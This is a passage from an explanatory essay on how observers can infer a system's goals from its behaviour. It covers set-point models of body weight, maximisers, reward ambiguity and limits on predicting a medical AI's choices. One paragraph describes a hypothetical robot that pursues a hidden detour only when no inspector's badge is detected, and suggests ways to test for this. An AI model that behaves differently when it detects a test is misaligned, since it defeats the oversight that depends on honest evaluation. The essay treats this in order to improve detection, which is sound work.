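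The spread of obesity since the 1980s is evidence against a fixed set point, as is the weight people gain at college or after marrying. Defenders can reply that the set point moved, but Speakman and colleagues object that a point which depends on marital status or television is not "set". Set points can move, as they do in a fever, but a hypothesis that allows anything to move them would fit any result.

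Speakman and colleagues find a third model attractive, in which the body has two limits. It resists weight loss below the lower limit, which protects against starvation, and weight gain above the upper one, which once protected against predators. Between the limits, the environment largely determines weight. People's upper limits differ, which would explain why plentiful food makes only some people obese. *Obesity* adds an evolutionary argument that tight control around a single value would evolve only if body fat had an unrealistically large effect on mortality. However, *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* says that how the body stays below the upper limit is completely unknown.

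The models lead to different expectations about eating and weight.

| Model | Eating after a spell of overfeeding | Weight if food becomes permanently more appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Passive balance, like the lake | Returns to normal at once | Settles higher |
| Feedback on appetite, no set point | Stays low until the extra weight has gone | Settles higher |
| Set point, proportional feedback | Stays low until the extra weight has gone | Settles higher |
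| Set point, with an integrator | Stays low at first | Returns to the set point |
| Two limits | Falls only if weight has passed the upper limit | Rises, but not far past the upper limit |

The second and third rows are identical, so overfeeding experiments can't tell them apart. Testing the two limits would require applying pushes of different sizes to people who start at different distances from their limits.

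The directions in which fat and eating change can also show where an influence acts. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* points out that exercising animals lose fat but eat more, because exercise changes their energy balance. An influence on appetite instead moves fat and eating in the same direction.

Researchers still disagree about whether the body regulates fat around a set point. Speakman and Hall (2023) list seven models, one of which treats the apparent regulation of fat as an illusion, while *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* still interprets overfeeding studies as evidence that the body defends a set point. An observer can reasonably conclude that the body opposes changes in weight, but not that it aims for a particular weight.

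### Objectives without a set point

Some systems try to make a quantity as large as possible. Suppose a robot gathers ten coins a minute and an observer takes 50 away. A robot with a set point of 200 coins would replace them and then stop. A robot that wants as many coins as possible is already gathering as fast as it can, so it will always have 50 fewer coins than it would have had otherwise. Because the disturbance has its full effect, Powers's test would wrongly suggest that the robot has no interest in the number of coins.

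Looking for convergence can be more informative than looking for a steady variable. The observer checks whether the system and its surroundings, taken together, move from a wide range of starting arrangements into a much smaller set of target arrangements, even if disturbed on the way. A growing tree does this. If a gardener cuts off a branch, the tree grows into a different shape but still becomes a full-grown tree. An observer looking for a steady height or shape would find neither while the tree was growing.

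The observer could test the coin robot by starting it in different rooms, blocking its usual corridor and moving the largest pile of coins. If the robot still reaches the largest pile, and replaying its old moves would not get it there, it is probably seeking coins.

Looking for convergence broadens the search because the target can be a large set of states, and the observer doesn't have to separate the controller from the thing it controls. But a ball rolling into a valley also converges. *Defining optimization* accepts that most definitions of optimisation will include such simple cases, which it calls boring. Obstacles help to distinguish these cases from systems with objectives, since gravity won't carry a ball over a barrier, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom might lift it over. A quantity with no upper limit, such as wealth, has no final state to converge on, so the observer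 has to look for continued growth instead.

A maximiser can also look like a controller with a set point if a limit stops it from increasing a variable further. Trees, for example, stop growing taller at the height where they can no longer transport sugars up and down the trunk. The observer can tell a maximiser from a controller by relaxing the limit, since only the maximiser will then increase the variable.

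### Objectives that tests miss

A sprinkler system that switches on at 70 degrees does nothing while an observer varies the temperature between 10 and 30. Similarly, a person who tries to keep their weight between two limits might not respond to a small change when they are well within them. Larger disturbances may reveal such goals, and in a simulator they do no harm. Recordings of rare extremes can help where experiments would be dangerous. Neither method can cover every situation, so the observer should report the range tested with the result.

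Weakness can also hide a goal. If a robot picks up and places a block successfully 70 per cent of the time, and a tower needs four successes in a row, the robot will finish only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of its towers even when it does its best. An observer who expected a determined builder to finish most of them would underestimate the robot's commitment. Comparing its results with the 24 per cent that its abilities allow avoids this mistake, and would still show that a robot finishing only 5 per cent was falling short of what it could do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* makes this kind of comparison for language models.

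This doesn't help if the system can do nothing at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a stone that craves cheese but behaves like any other stone. If the system can move but is weak, an observer can remove obstacles, such as heavy doors, and see which of the new routes it takes.

A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. If a delivery robot detours to a shop only when no inspector's badge is in range, inspectors wearing badges will see no sign that it steers toward the shop. An observer who knows that the badge is the cue could vary the badge and the inspection separately, leaving the badge in an ordinary corridor one day and inspecting without it the next. If the cue is unknown, the best option may be to study disturbances that occur in everyday use, such as a blocked corridor, because nothing marks them as tests.

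### One policy, many rewards

Even a complete record of a policy's behaviour doesn't determine its reward. For any policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation, we can define a reward of 1 for choosing that action and 0 for any other. The policy then receives the maximum reward at every step, and any departure from it loses a point. Abel and colleagues jokingly suggest that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and the same construction works for other things that aren't agents.

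The ambiguity remains even when the observer considers only plausible rewards. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every minute it takes. A second reward does the same, but also adds 1 point for each metre the robot moves closer to the destination and subtracts 1 for each metre it moves away. If the robot starts 50 metres away and arrives, these extra points add up to 50, whatever route it takes. Both rewards therefore rank all successful routes in the same order.

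An experimenter can test whether a robot values getting closer to its destination or only arriving there by locking the destination's door. A robot that values getting closer should still approach the door, while one that values only arrival has no reason to. An observer who can't intervene has to add an assumption to distinguish the two rewards, such as that simpler rewards are more likely.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

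Knowing an agent's objective may not be enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who has seen an agent's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. They make the generous assumptions that the observer can see the agent's utility, that the agent maximises it according to a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly gives the effects of every decision in the first environment.

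In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and tries to maximise recoveries. The patients are of five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart directly. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in the high category. The table shows two models the AI might have.

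| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers without the second drug | Recovers with it, under model 1 | Recovers with it, under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | On B only | On B only | On B only |
| 2 | Low | On B only | On neither | On A only |
| 3 | Low | On A only | On B only | On A only |
| 4 | High | On both | On both | On both |
| 5 | Low | On neither | On B only | On A only |

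Without the second drug, both models correctly imply that 40 per cent of patients recover on A and 60 per cent on B. With it, model 1 implies 20 per cent on A and 80 per cent on B, so the AI would choose B. Model 2 implies 80 per cent on A and 40 per cent on B, so it would choose A. Since both models fit everything that happened in the first environment, the observer can't tell which one the AI has.

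The uncertainty comes from the patients with low blood pressure. Types 1 and 4 already have high blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. They contribute 40 percentage points to B's recovery rate and 20 to A's, so B leads by 20 points among them. The other 60 per cent of patients have never had high blood pressure, and the AI might expect all of them to recover only on A, or all of them to recover only on B. It could therefore estimate B's total advantage at anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = +80 points.

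For a case like this one, Bellot and colleagues' theorem says that

the observer can rule out A if and only if B's lead among patients already seen in the new condition > the share of patients never seen in it

If 80 per cent of patients already had high blood pressure, and they contributed 60 points to B's recovery rate and 20 to A's, B would lead by 40 points. The other 20 per cent, whose response is unknown, could reduce that lead by at most 20 points, so the AI would have to choose B.

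Bellot and colleagues also prove that the range narrows if the observer knows that the agent understands the effects of its decisions in several environments. If the observer knows that something about a variable will change but not how, they can't rule out any decision.

The range widens if the AI pursues a proxy. Suppose the proxy counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as healthy. B's advantage could then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, the advantage could be anywhere from −100 to +100, and we can't infer anything about the AI's choice from its past behaviour.

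These are worst-case limits because they allow every model that fits the data, even implausible ones. An observer who knows more about the causal structure can narrow them. The limits apply to predictions made before anyone has tried the new environment. Giving some patients the second drug and watching which treatment the AI chooses would answer the original question directly.

### Does a goal depend on the observer?

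In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

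They also doubt that analysts can read goals from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to predict each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights don't encode the task, because running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

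Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes a choice of what counts as adapting. A fixed policy that responds differently to different observations adapts if any change of action counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. The earlier disagreement over whether a frozen policy can be an agent is partly about this choice.

Observers who choose different frames of reference can still agree on what will happen. For example, a train's speed depends on the frame, but observers in different frames agree on whether two trains will collide. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing between frames by their predictive power, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice.

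A description of a goal is testable if it rules something out in advance. If the mouse wants one particular piece of cheese, it should ignore a replacement, but if it wants any cheese, it should take the replacement. Experiments can therefore help determine how detailed the description should be. The reward constructed from a policy's own actions isn't testable, because nobody can write it down for a new situation until the policy has acted there. If two descriptions make the same predictions in every situation the observer cares about, those situations can't distinguish them, but the choice between them makes no practical difference there.

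A prediction can fail because the proposed goal is wrong or because the agent is mistaken about the effects of its actions. If the medical AI chose treatment A for patients on the second drug, it might not be trying to maximise recoveries, or it might wrongly expect A to work better. An observer should therefore test a proposed goal where the agent has had a chance to learn what its actions do. If the AI had seen many patients on the second drug recover more often with B than with A and still chose A, that would be much stronger evidence against the goal.
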